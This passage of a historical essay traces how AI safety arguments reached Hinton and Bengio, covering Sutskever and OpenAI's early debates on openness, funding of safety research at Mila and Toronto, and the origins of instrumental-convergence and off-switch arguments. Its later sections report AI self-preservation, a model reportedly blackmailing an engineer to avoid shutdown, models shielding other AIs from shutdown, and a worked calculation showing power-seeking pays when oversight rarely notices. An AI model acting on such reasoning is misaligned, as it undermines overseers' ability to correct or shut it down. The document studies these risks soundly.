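Of all Hinton's former students, Ilya Sutskever had the best chance of bringing the safety community's arguments back to Toronto. He met many of its leading members in January 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. Three weeks later he was discussing a rationalist essay about AI risk with his co-founders. He and Hinton have stayed in touch, but there is little evidence that he passed any of these arguments on to Hinton. He probably influenced Hinton's views most through the chatbots he helped build.

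### From Toronto to OpenAI

Sutskever is known to have believed, while in Toronto, that neural networks would keep improving with more data. He may also have worried about what a very capable network would do, but nobody seems to have recorded it. *Heard It Through the AI*, a profile in U of T Magazine, describes him as trying to create "a human-friendly artificial intelligence", but it dates from his years at OpenAI, so it doesn't show what he thought as a student. His later court testimony doesn't help much either, because the lawyers asked mostly about OpenAI.

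Sutskever was in contact with the safety community by January 2015, when he attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, nearly two years after he moved to Google. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had Bostrom and Musk among its speakers and Yudkowsky on its panel. Sutskever is not on the programme, so his attendance shows only that he could have heard the arguments.

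Conn's (2015) review of the institute's year, *2015*, lists Sutskever as a speaker at its dinner for the media in San Francisco on 29 June, alongside Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. The institute is unlikely to have put him in front of journalists if he thought its concerns were silly, so he probably agreed at least that researchers should work on safety.

Sutskever then turned down $6 million a year from Google to join OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Musk has said that recruiting Sutskever was the key moment in the end of his own friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page (Fortune, 2023).

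The founders were already thinking about dangerous technology. On 20 November 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk a plan for a board made up of the two of them, Sutskever and two outsiders. His proposed bylaws required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

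### Scott Alexander's objection

OpenAI announced its launch on 11 December, and Altman told an interviewer that anything it developed would be available to everyone. Six days later the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander published a long objection, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander 2015), which the Future of Life Institute also put on its website. He imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and would win a fair race because he skips the testing. Dr. Good therefore needs a large lead, which she might get if the best researchers join her. If she publishes her work as she goes along, she loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download it and finish without the tests.

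How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. A hard takeoff is a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, though Alexander's example starts lower, with a toy AI that is about as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. If AI improves slowly, many people will have similar systems and time to correct them, and sharing could stop any one company from becoming too powerful. A hard takeoff would leave no time for that.

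Alexander gave two main reasons to expect a hard takeoff. The first was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but people needed only tens of thousands of years more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. This is a rather weak argument, because much of the later progress came from people passing on what they had learned, without a comparable change in their brains. He also suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles, after which they could reach human intelligence by simulating more neurons, and exceed it by simulating ten times as many. This argument has held up better, since larger networks and more computing power have produced much of the progress since 2015, although over years rather than a single month.

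He also argued that a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. Computers do what people tell them to do, which may not be what people meant. When Google Maps directs someone off a cliff, Google can fix the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being fixed. Testing it when it is only as capable as a cow might not reveal the problem, because a superhuman system would have many more options.

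Alexander considered the case for openness, but he thought that competitors or governments could probably deal with an AI monopoly, as they had dealt with Microsoft, and that even a world run by Google would be much better than extinction. Someone who expects AI to make its owners extremely powerful, but not overnight, could reasonably find him too relaxed about monopoly. Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

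### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk a link to the essay. Earlier public copies of the emails hid his name, but the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes it. Once all the times are converted to Pacific time, the exchange took just under an hour:

| Time | Sender | Recipients | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:12 | Hassabis | Musk | Says that open-sourcing AI won't solve the safety problem, and links to Alexander's essay |
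| 8:18 | Musk | Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman | Forwards the email |
| 9:06 | Sutskever | Musk, Altman, Brockman | Summarises the essay and answers it |
| 9:11 | Musk | Sutskever, with copies to Altman and Brockman | "Yup" |

A rationalist's essay reached Sutskever through Hassabis, the head of a rival company. Hassabis's concern was probably sincere, since he had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, but he also had commercial reasons to dislike a competitor that gave its research away.

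Sutskever began by summarizing the article. If a hard takeoff occurs, he wrote, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then sharing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. This is a good summary, except that Alexander was mainly worried about careless people rather than unscrupulous ones. He joked that he would be delighted if a villain could control the first superintelligence at all.

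Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become "less open" as human-level AI came nearer. He wrote that the company's name was a promise to share the benefits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. When OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, VentureBeat left out his opening words about the article and reported that he was "clearly concerned" about the scenario. The sentence it quoted was his summary of someone else's argument, though he may have been concerned himself.

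His answer also works better if there is no hard takeoff, because OpenAI could share less as AI came closer only if it could tell how close AI was. In Alexander's scenario, there might be very little warning, and the basic principles OpenAI had published in its early years might already be enough for Dr. Amoral. Sutskever had accepted that secrecy would be necessary one day, but he had not accepted that openness was already dangerous.

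The emails don't establish that Alexander persuaded OpenAI to become less open. Altman had proposed his rule about dangerous technology six weeks before them, and Sutskever had heard from the safety community a year before them. Sutskever also replied quickly and easily, which suggests that he already knew the argument. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), a post that Sutskever co-signed, the company later quoted his remark about being less open to show that Musk had agreed with it.

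### How soon he expected powerful AI

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build human-level AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas, and that huge computers mattered less than good people. By July 2017 he put much more weight on hardware. He wrote to Musk and Brockman that neural networks had been "right all along" and had only needed modern computers. He thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" (human-level general AI), if researchers had the right algorithm. He expected them to find it within another two to four years.

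That put human-level AI at around 2023 to 2025. It was partly a pitch for money, and some of his nearer predictions were far too optimistic, including one that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. But he expected human-level AI much sooner than his old teacher, Hinton, who told Ford a year later to expect a wait of at least a decade. If Sutskever ever told Hinton his forecast, Hinton wasn't convinced.

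The same email lists what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best results each year, many more graphics cards, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list doesn't include safety research. Sutskever apparently thought at the time that the main way to make AI safe was for the right people to build it first. He also worried about who would control AI, a danger Alexander had played down. That September he wrote to Musk about the fear that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship".

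Sutskever and Bengio both signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The principles had such broad support that we can infer little more about Sutskever's views from his signature.

### Superalignment and the removal of Altman

Sutskever made his best-known warning in July 2023, when he and his colleague Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. They wrote that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton had been giving similar warnings in public for two months, so he could have encouraged Sutskever to speak, or the reverse.

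That November Sutskever helped remove Altman as chief executive. His sworn testimony about the dispute mostly concerns honesty and management, though many people assumed it was about safety. In October 2025 he gave a deposition in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He confirmed sending the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had spent about that long collecting evidence.

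Reports of the trial differ on how much Sutskever's criticism of Altman concerned safety. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* paraphrases him as saying that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to a safe environment for developing AI. WIRED quotes him as saying that an environment "where executives don't have the correct information" is not conducive to reaching "any grand goal". The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and it covers safety only as one goal among others.

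Sutskever had known some of the safety community's people and arguments for years, but he didn't automatically take its side, and he doesn't come across in the deposition as part of an effective altruist plot. He had only "vague knowledge" that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted with him, had been associated with Open Philanthropy. After she published an article praising Anthropic, he at one point supported asking her to leave the board. When Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger with OpenAI the weekend after Altman's removal, he was "very unhappy about it".

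### What came back to Toronto

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. In his deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion and disclosed very little about its research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

Hinton gave a different reason when the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked him in June 2025. In The Singju Post's transcript, he says he thinks Sutskever left OpenAI because of safety concerns. Both explanations could be true, since the new company is supposed to make superintelligence safe. But Hinton admitted he had no inside information. He and Sutskever sometimes have lunch when Sutskever visits his parents in Toronto, but Sutskever doesn't talk to him about what happened at OpenAI. Hinton thinks Sutskever believes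 AI can be made safe, but Sutskever won't tell him how.

These lunches are the best evidence of contact between the two men, though Hinton says Sutskever tells him little about what outsiders would most like to know. Hinton still trusts him. He told Bartlett that Sutskever has "a good moral compass", and agreed that Sutskever's departure was some reason to believe there was a problem at OpenAI. A year earlier, he had told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted OpenAI to spend significant resources on it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, did not (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever has therefore influenced what Hinton says about OpenAI, largely because Hinton knows his character.

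There is much less evidence that Sutskever influenced Hinton's view of extinction risk. Hinton has mentioned their regular talks and Sutskever's concern, but he hasn't said when they began to discuss risk, and he credits Roger Grosse with encouraging him to go public. Neither Hinton nor Sutskever has described a conversation that changed Hinton's mind, though private conversations usually leave no record. Hinton respected Sutskever so much that Sutskever's worry may still have mattered to him.

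Hinton told Bartlett that Sutskever was "probably the most important person" behind the development of ChatGPT, because of his work on earlier versions such as GPT-2. ChatGPT impressed Hinton and alarmed Bengio. Sutskever had left Toronto confident that neural networks would keep improving, and ten years later he had helped show Hinton that he had been right. The safety community deserves a little of the credit or blame for ChatGPT, since Alexander knew that several of the people behind OpenAI had read Bostrom and were worried about AI.

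Sutskever also returned to the University of Toronto to accept an honorary doctorate, and told the audience that AI would affect their lives whether they liked it or not. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* describes the speech. He had already founded his new company, so the speech came at least a year after Hinton's warning and can't explain it.

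David Krueger returned to his old lab only after Bengio had become alarmed, so the best evidence that he influenced Bengio comes from his time as a student. Nick Frosst, who worked for Hinton at Google, is a useful comparison with Sutskever because he thinks Hinton is wrong about extinction. Hinton knew both Frosst and Sutskever well, and they disagreed, so he had to make up his own mind.

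## Who paid for safety research at the two labs, and what was built?

Mila received money from the safety community in 2017, a year before Bengio told Ford that fears of extinction were science fiction. The funder, Open Philanthropy, is known to have made four grants there, worth about US$4.7 million in total. Toronto's funding is harder to trace, and the clearest example is a gift for Hinton's public work that came nearly three years after he left Google.

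### Open Philanthropy's grants to Mila

| When | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May or July 2017 | US$2.4 million over four years | Technical research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| After July 2017 | C$295,900 (US$237,931) | Research on AI consciousness and whether AI systems could deserve moral concern |
| By 2025 | US$2 million over two years | AI safety research |
| By 2025 | US$50,000 | A workshop on human-level AI |

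The first grant, from Open Philanthropy, is the best documented. Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal got $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, two professors at McGill, got the other $800,000. Open Philanthropy dates the grant to July, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, lists it under May. The difference may just be the time between approval and announcement.

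At the time, Open Philanthropy wanted more good technical research on safety and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks. Bengio's lab especially suited the second aim because many of the most talented young researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or companies. Any who became interested in safety in Montreal would take that interest with them.

Bengio had proposed several projects, though Open Philanthropy didn't hold him to a fixed plan. Some of its technical advisers had reservations about the projects, but Open Philanthropy wasn't very concerned because it expected researchers in such a new field to disagree. It wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its advisers and other grantees. So the grant was an open attempt to bring a deep-learning lab into the safety community, and the conversations may have mattered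 as much as any research.

Bengio said he could productively use $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount each year for four years. Open Philanthropy thought Mila was already fairly well funded and couldn't do much with extra money. A budget of $400,000 a year might pay for ten students, or for fewer people with doctorates. Bengio was willing to have some safety research in his lab, but he evidently didn't plan to devote the whole lab to it.

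Open Philanthropy also reported "significant overlap" between his perspective on safety and its own, which is a little surprising given what he told Ford the next year. He probably agreed that the research was worth doing and that his lab could do it well, but didn't share the funder's sense of danger. Open Philanthropy had met him and several of his students while getting to know machine-learning researchers. It doesn't name the students, though Krueger would have been an obvious person to talk to.

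The smaller grants had closer ties to the older safety community. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, before joining Open Philanthropy, investigated the grant on AI consciousness. Open Philanthropy intended it for postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops, in a project with the Université de Montréal and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Whether a machine could be conscious and whether it could escape human control are different questions, but many of the same people are interested in both. Jacob Steinhardt, the first Hinton lecturer, led the workshop on human-level AI that Open Philanthropy supported.

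### What the 2017 money produced

Nobody seems to have published a list of the research the 2017 grant funded. Open Philanthropy planned to talk to Bengio about his results after six months and then once a year, and to decide in 2020 whether to renew its support. It expected to renew if the work was going well and it better understood why he thought the work was useful. It would probably stop if he spent half or more of the money on research it didn't find promising.

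Open Philanthropy's later $2 million grant came to $1 million a year, up from $600,000 under the first. This suggests that it wasn't badly disappointed. But it isn't clear that the second grant was the planned renewal. If it came after Bengio's change of mind in 2023, Open Philanthropy had a new and much stronger reason to support his institute.

Bengio's students and co-investigators probably did most of whatever safety work the first grant supported, since his own main project was still reasoning in neural networks. The 2022 paper on reward hacking by Niki Howe, Krueger and two others is the kind of research Open Philanthropy wanted, but it appeared after the four-year grant ended, and there is no good evidence that the grant paid for it.

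Krueger's career also fits what Open Philanthropy hoped for, since he left Mila knowing both deep learning and AI safety and went on to teach at Cambridge. But he was already worried about AI risk when he arrived in Montreal in 2013, so Open Philanthropy's funding did not prompt his concern.

### How much of Mila's money this was

The safety grants were small by Mila's standards. In 2016 Google extended its earlier support by giving a team of Mila professors $3.36 million, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant. *Google Is Stepping Up Its Giving for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Google was also opening a lab in Montreal at about that time, under Hugo Larochelle, who had earned his doctorate at the Université de Montréal. Companies were hiring so many academics that some people doubted whether a few million dollars in grants made up for the loss. Bengio, who told VentureBeat, "I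 don't need to get the millions, I'm fine," stayed at the university.

Public funding was much larger. The federal government had already announced C$200 million for three Montreal universities working on AI and big data. It's unclear how much of this reached Bengio's colleagues, but even a tenth would have been roughly US$15 million, about six times the 2017 safety grant.

The Quebec government gave Mila another C$36 million in February 2026 (Mila, 2026). BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila's AI research* says the money came from the province's five-year innovation strategy. At about C$1.40 to the US dollar, the grant is more than five times the total Open Philanthropy is known to have given Mila.

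Governments mostly had purposes other than safety research. The province wanted to keep its reputation as a leader in AI, including in ethical and responsible development. A federal agreement with Mila, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, runs from 2021–22 to 2026–27. One expected result is that employees of partner organisations become better able to adopt and commercialise AI.

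Safety money could pay for a group of researchers at Mila, but the institute never depended on it. Calculating the safety funders' share would require Mila's total income for a particular year, but student funding allows a rough comparison. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 474 scholarships, worth more than C$9 million, awarded to its students in about a year. If Open Philanthropy's later grant was running at the time, it brought in about C$1.4 million a year, less than a sixth of the value of the scholarships. The scholarship total doesn't include funding for professors' salaries, computers or hundreds of company projects.

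### LawZero

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without pursuing goals. It could also check the behaviour of other AI systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the name refers to the rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not harm humanity.

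LawZero started with 15 researchers and almost US$30 million. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among LawZero's donors. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, belong to the safety community. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has broader interests. It isn't clear how much each donor gave.

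Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, or about US$20 million a year. That was about fifty times the $400,000 a year he had told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that he could use for safety research. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* compares his budget with the tens of billions of dollars spent each year by the companies he was worried about, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

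The next donors came from further afield. In August 2025 LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and said it had now raised more than US$35 million. It didn't disclose the size of the grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, but the new total was about US$5 million higher than at the launch. The foundation was paying for new algorithms and ways of testing AI systems.

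Governments followed in 2026. In February, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Ottawa also promised to back the nonprofit, though no one had yet given a figure. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* quotes the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, saying that safety research "cannot be an afterthought".

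On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million in funding for LawZero. LawZero (2026) describes the sum as "up to" C$300 million, so the final amount could be lower, although *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) treats all of it as secured. The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin, and computing facilities in Canada that LawZero will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

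LawZero began largely with the safety community's money, but if the governments pay in full, they will have given it about six times as much as its earlier donors. The founding donors' US$30 million would then be about 12% of the money LawZero is known to have raised. The safety community's share would be smaller still, because some of that US$30 million came from Schmidt Sciences.

Solomon defended the investment partly as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", which a government can want without being especially worried about extinction. The new funding is slightly awkward for LawZero, which has said it chose to be a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. It now has to show that it can stay independent of two governments.

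LawZero started inside Mila, and many of its researchers have connections there. Bengio, who founded Mila, stepped down as its scientific director in March 2025 and became an adviser, which left him more time for safety research and international policy. He now does much of his safety work through LawZero. Larochelle, another of his former students, became Mila's scientific director in September 2025 after running the Montreal lab of Google, which had helped to fund Mila.

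The number of LawZero staff who came from the safety community is harder to determine. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, previously ran BrainBox AI, which makes software for heating and cooling buildings. A connection to Mila doesn't show whether a researcher came from the safety community, because researchers can arrive already worried about AI, as Krueger did, or become worried there.

### Money in Toronto

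Toronto's best-known safety gift came from Good Ventures, the source of Open Philanthropy's money. In January 2026 it gave US$700,000 to support Hinton's work as a public advocate, the university announced in *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The gift lets him choose the events and conversations where he thinks he can do the most good. The Mila grants, by contrast, paid mainly for research. Hinton had been warning the public since 2023 without the gift.

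Hinton called philanthropy very important for safety research, but said the problem was that philanthropists paid for most of it. He estimated that companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter and 1% into safety.

He works through the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which the Schwartz Reisman Foundation paid to establish in 2019. The institute brings together scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars, and it covers much more than human extinction. Its founding gift came four years before Hinton's warning, so the university already had a place for research on the effects of AI.

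Two of the Toronto professors who wrote or talked with Hinton about AI risk also hold posts connected with the institute. Sheila McIlraith, its research lead, is trying to build AI systems that account for how their decisions affect others' welfare and ability to act. Roger Grosse holds one of its chairs.

Schmidt Sciences gave Grosse a fellowship in 2024, but it also chose Mila's David Rolnick, who works on AI and climate, as one of 25 early-career fellows sharing up to US$12 million. The fellowship alone therefore doesn't show that Grosse is interested in existential risk. His research plans are better evidence of what he cares about.

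### What Bengio's colleagues thought

Many people at Mila were unhappy when Bengio began warning about extinction. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio* (October 2023), he said the most common response came from people who worried mainly about discrimination and human rights. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would distract from existing injustices, such as the concentration of power and the lack of a voice for minorities and people in other countries.

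Bengio had little reason to be surprised, since he had made much the same argument to Ford in 2018.

Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, the three Mila researchers who criticised the extinction warnings in July 2023, explained their position to a member of the safety community that September. They didn't want anyone to stop studying the risk. Richards was happy for people to hold conferences about it and even for funders to devote themselves to it. But he opposed making it a global priority like climate change, with every government paying for it and all researchers expected to think about it.

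He worried about politicians' limited attention. If a minister remembers three dangers from a long list, he said, one will certainly be extinction, and it may displace a warning against using biased models to decide on mortgages. Sridhar thought the open letters could also draw money and people away from research on AI ethics or on making today's narrower systems do what people want. She considered existential risk research too mathematical, with too little attention to misuse.

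The first worry is easier to test against events than the second. Bengio kept working on misuse after he started to talk about extinction, and in a 2023 paper he, Hinton and others called for funding for both safety and ethical use. But attention and grants are limited, and LawZero's donors could have paid for research on discrimination instead, though nobody has shown whether they would have.

Richards also complained that mainstream AI researchers who had recently become worried about extinction had begun attaching confidence intervals to guesses, a habit he traced to rationalist writing. He compared them to a palaeontologist who doesn't know what colour a dinosaur was. She could ask her colleagues for probabilities and combine them, but the result would only look like knowledge.

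Richards doesn't seem to have named Bengio, who a month earlier had published an estimate, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. Bengio may have picked up this way of talking from the safety community, but he had also worked with probabilities his whole career, so he hardly needed to learn it from LawZero's future donors or LessWrong. Richards's doubt that anyone can justify such a range is a better objection than his guess about where the habit came from.

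The two sides disagreed less than it appeared in public. Richards said he would have supported the May 2023 statement if it had called extinction "something that researchers need to consider". Bengio had held almost exactly that view from about 2016 until ChatGPT alarmed him. The three critics also thought both sides could campaign together for AI audits, interpretable systems and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

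### How many people work on safety now

There seems to be no reliable count of safety researchers at either lab, partly because people disagree about which work counts as safety research. Someone who tries to stop a chatbot from inventing facts is working on safety in one sense, but may have no interest in whether AI could take control from people.

Mila had 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers in the autumn of 2025. LawZero's 15 original researchers would have been about 1% of that total. Krueger and others work on existential risk at Mila itself, but even fifty such researchers would make up less than 4% of its faculty and student researchers.

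Mila mostly highlighted other work that year, including projects on safer refrigerants, fake political images, medical scans, autism diagnosis and satellite data. One team studied why models hallucinate, and another reviewed nearly 800 ways of measuring the ethical effects of AI, most of which dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. None of the featured projects was mainly about people losing control of AI. An annual report is partly advertising, and its editors may prefer projects that appeal to companies and governments, so this one probably understates Mila's safety research. It did mention Mila's part in launching LawZero and in the first International AI Safety Report. It also said that Catherine Régis, a Mila professor, had become co-chair of a national research programme on AI safety.

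In Toronto, Grosse, McIlraith and David Duvenaud all work on safety and can train students. It is unknown how many of those students share Hinton's fear of extinction. Grosse now divides his time between the university and Anthropic's alignment team in Silicon Valley.

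## Whose arguments do Hinton and Bengio use?

Hinton and Bengio have explained their worries so many times that it is fairly easy to trace where their arguments came from, using their technical terms, favourite examples and citations. Both men use an argument about subgoals that the safety community developed. Hinton's best-known argument, that digital copies can share what they learn, also has earlier versions, but he seems to have reached it through his own work on hardware. Bengio's proposed solution, Scientist AI, is a new way of training a kind of system that the safety community had debated for years.

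### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

Hinton likes to explain the danger of AI with the example of a trip to the airport. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he says that someone who wants to get there sets a subgoal, such as finding a taxi. He says an AI system that can set its own subgoals will quickly notice that getting more control makes all its other goals easier to achieve. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he added that such a system would also try to survive, because it can't finish a task if someone has turned it off. He stressed that the system would work this out by reasoning rather than act on instinct.

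A system can seek power without being given ambition or malice, as long as it has a goal, can plan, and is in a situation where more power would help. But seeking power is also risky. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of finishing a task in the ordinary way. Taking extra control would raise that to 99% if nobody noticed, but one time in ten people would notice and shut the system down. Its overall chance would then fall to about 89%, so a good planner wouldn't try. If people noticed only one time in a hundred, its chance would rise to about 98%, and taking control would be worth the risk. The argument therefore gets stronger as systems become better at avoiding notice, and it is weak for a system that does one small job and stops.

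The general worry is older than the argument about subgoals. In AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell traces it to Alan Turing. Turing predicted in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered turning off their power at strategic moments. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't interfere with had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and hoped that the first such machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it.

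None of the three explained why a machine with a harmless goal would seek power. Russell and Norvig's textbook credits an early example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who suggested that a program trying to solve a hard mathematical problem might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro probably made the first clear general statement of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*, where he listed useful subgoals including survival, resources, better technology and keeping one's present goals. Russell summarized it in *Human Compatible* by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

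Bengio plainly took his argument about self-preservation from AI safety researchers. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in mid-2023, says that self-preservation may emerge as a "convergent instrumental goal", a phrase close to Bostrom's own, and credits "the AI safety literature". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell by name. Bengio also told Wiblin in April 2026 that he had read some of the safety literature before he became alarmed.

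Hinton gives no source for the argument in his interviews with PBS and Thompson, but that doesn't mean much, because people seldom give citations on television. He didn't need Bostrom for the word "subgoal", which researchers had used for decades to describe how programs break a task into steps, and he could have worked out the rest of the argument himself. But he had met Bostrom in 2015 and talked to Grosse about the risk shortly before he went public, and he was repeating a well-known argument within days of leaving Google. He most likely borrowed it, though it isn't clear from whom.

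Bengio's case for worrying doesn't depend entirely on this argument. In his FAQ, he asks readers to estimate four probabilities: that within ten years a midsize company could afford superhuman AI; that someone would then deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe; that someone would instruct it in a way that made it dangerously misaligned; and that existing defences would protect us. Someone who put each at 50% would get about a 19% chance of catastrophe. If the same person decided that misalignment was impossible, the figure would fall only to 12.5%, because a malicious user could still cause the catastrophe. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Bengio can be very worried while being less than certain about the safety community's favourite argument.

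He now also emphasises a different reason AI systems might try to survive. Companies first train language models to predict human writing, and the people who wrote it mostly wanted to stay alive. A model might imitate that drive without working out that survival is useful. He told 80,000 Hours that some models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. People often protect their own kind, but it isn't obvious how doing so would help a model with its own task. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the same explanation and cites 2022 work by Richard Ngo and colleagues, so the idea isn't original to Bengio.

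Hinton tends to mix the two explanations. When Thompson asked what worried him most about current models, he described one that had decided to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off. He said it had learned to do this from text on the internet, and also that it knew it couldn't achieve its goals if it was off. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. Changing the training text might reduce imitation, but it wouldn't stop a system that could work out the advantages of blackmail for itself.

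### Russell's machine that doesn't know what people want

By 2015 Russell was proposing that machines learn what people value by watching them. In *Human Compatible* he argues that a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences would have a reason to let people turn it off.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues had worked out the mathematics in a 2016 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +10, and a 40% chance that she treasures them, which would make it worth −10. It has three options:

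- **Act at once.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2.
- **Turn itself off.** Nothing happens, so the value is 0.
- **Tell the owner and leave the switch to her.** If she wants the papers gone, she lets the robot continue, for +10. If she treasures them, she turns it off, for 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The robot does best by leaving the decision to its owner. This earns it 4 points more on average than acting at once, because acting has a 40% chance of being a mistake that loses 10 points, and she would prevent that mistake. A robot that was certain she wanted the papers gone would expect 10 points whether it acted at once or left the decision to her, so it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

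This result assumes that the owner is rational, meaning she knows what she wants and always acts on it. If she instead makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether or not she wants the papers, leaving the decision to her is worth +5. At an error rate of 40% it is worth only +2, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better to ignore her. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if its owner is wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. A robot that had become 95% sure of her wishes would stop deferring to her if she made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

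The machine's reason to accept correction shrinks as it learns, which is a serious weakness because people make mistakes. Yudkowsky has objected that a machine that had learned everything it could about human wishes would have no reason left to defer, even if its designers had got something wrong at the start. The machine also needs to know how often its owner makes mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result shows that it can't learn this just from watching her.

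The game also depends on the switch working. In his FAQ, Bengio refers readers who want to "just unplug the AI" to an overview of the difficulties by Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher. A system might gain power too quickly or too quietly for anyone to react, or spread copies of itself, and people who depend on it might resist turning it off. Sourbut had posted the overview on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, and Bengio was recommending it by the summer of 2023.

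Bengio uses Russell's account of the problem much more than his solution. He borrows Russell's comparison with fossil fuel companies, which have done enormous harm in pursuit of profit, and his example of gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction as a side effect of other goals. But he says it isn't yet clear how anyone could guarantee that agents built using "the Human Compatible approach" would do what people want.

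Hinton doesn't seem to rely on Russell's solution. In 2025 he told Thompson that he wanted research institutes to find out how to train AI systems to be benevolent. The most powerful ones could then control any malevolent ones, "because we won't be able to". Russell wants people to remain able to correct machines, whereas Hinton expects that they will have to trust some machines to be kind.

### What identical copies can share

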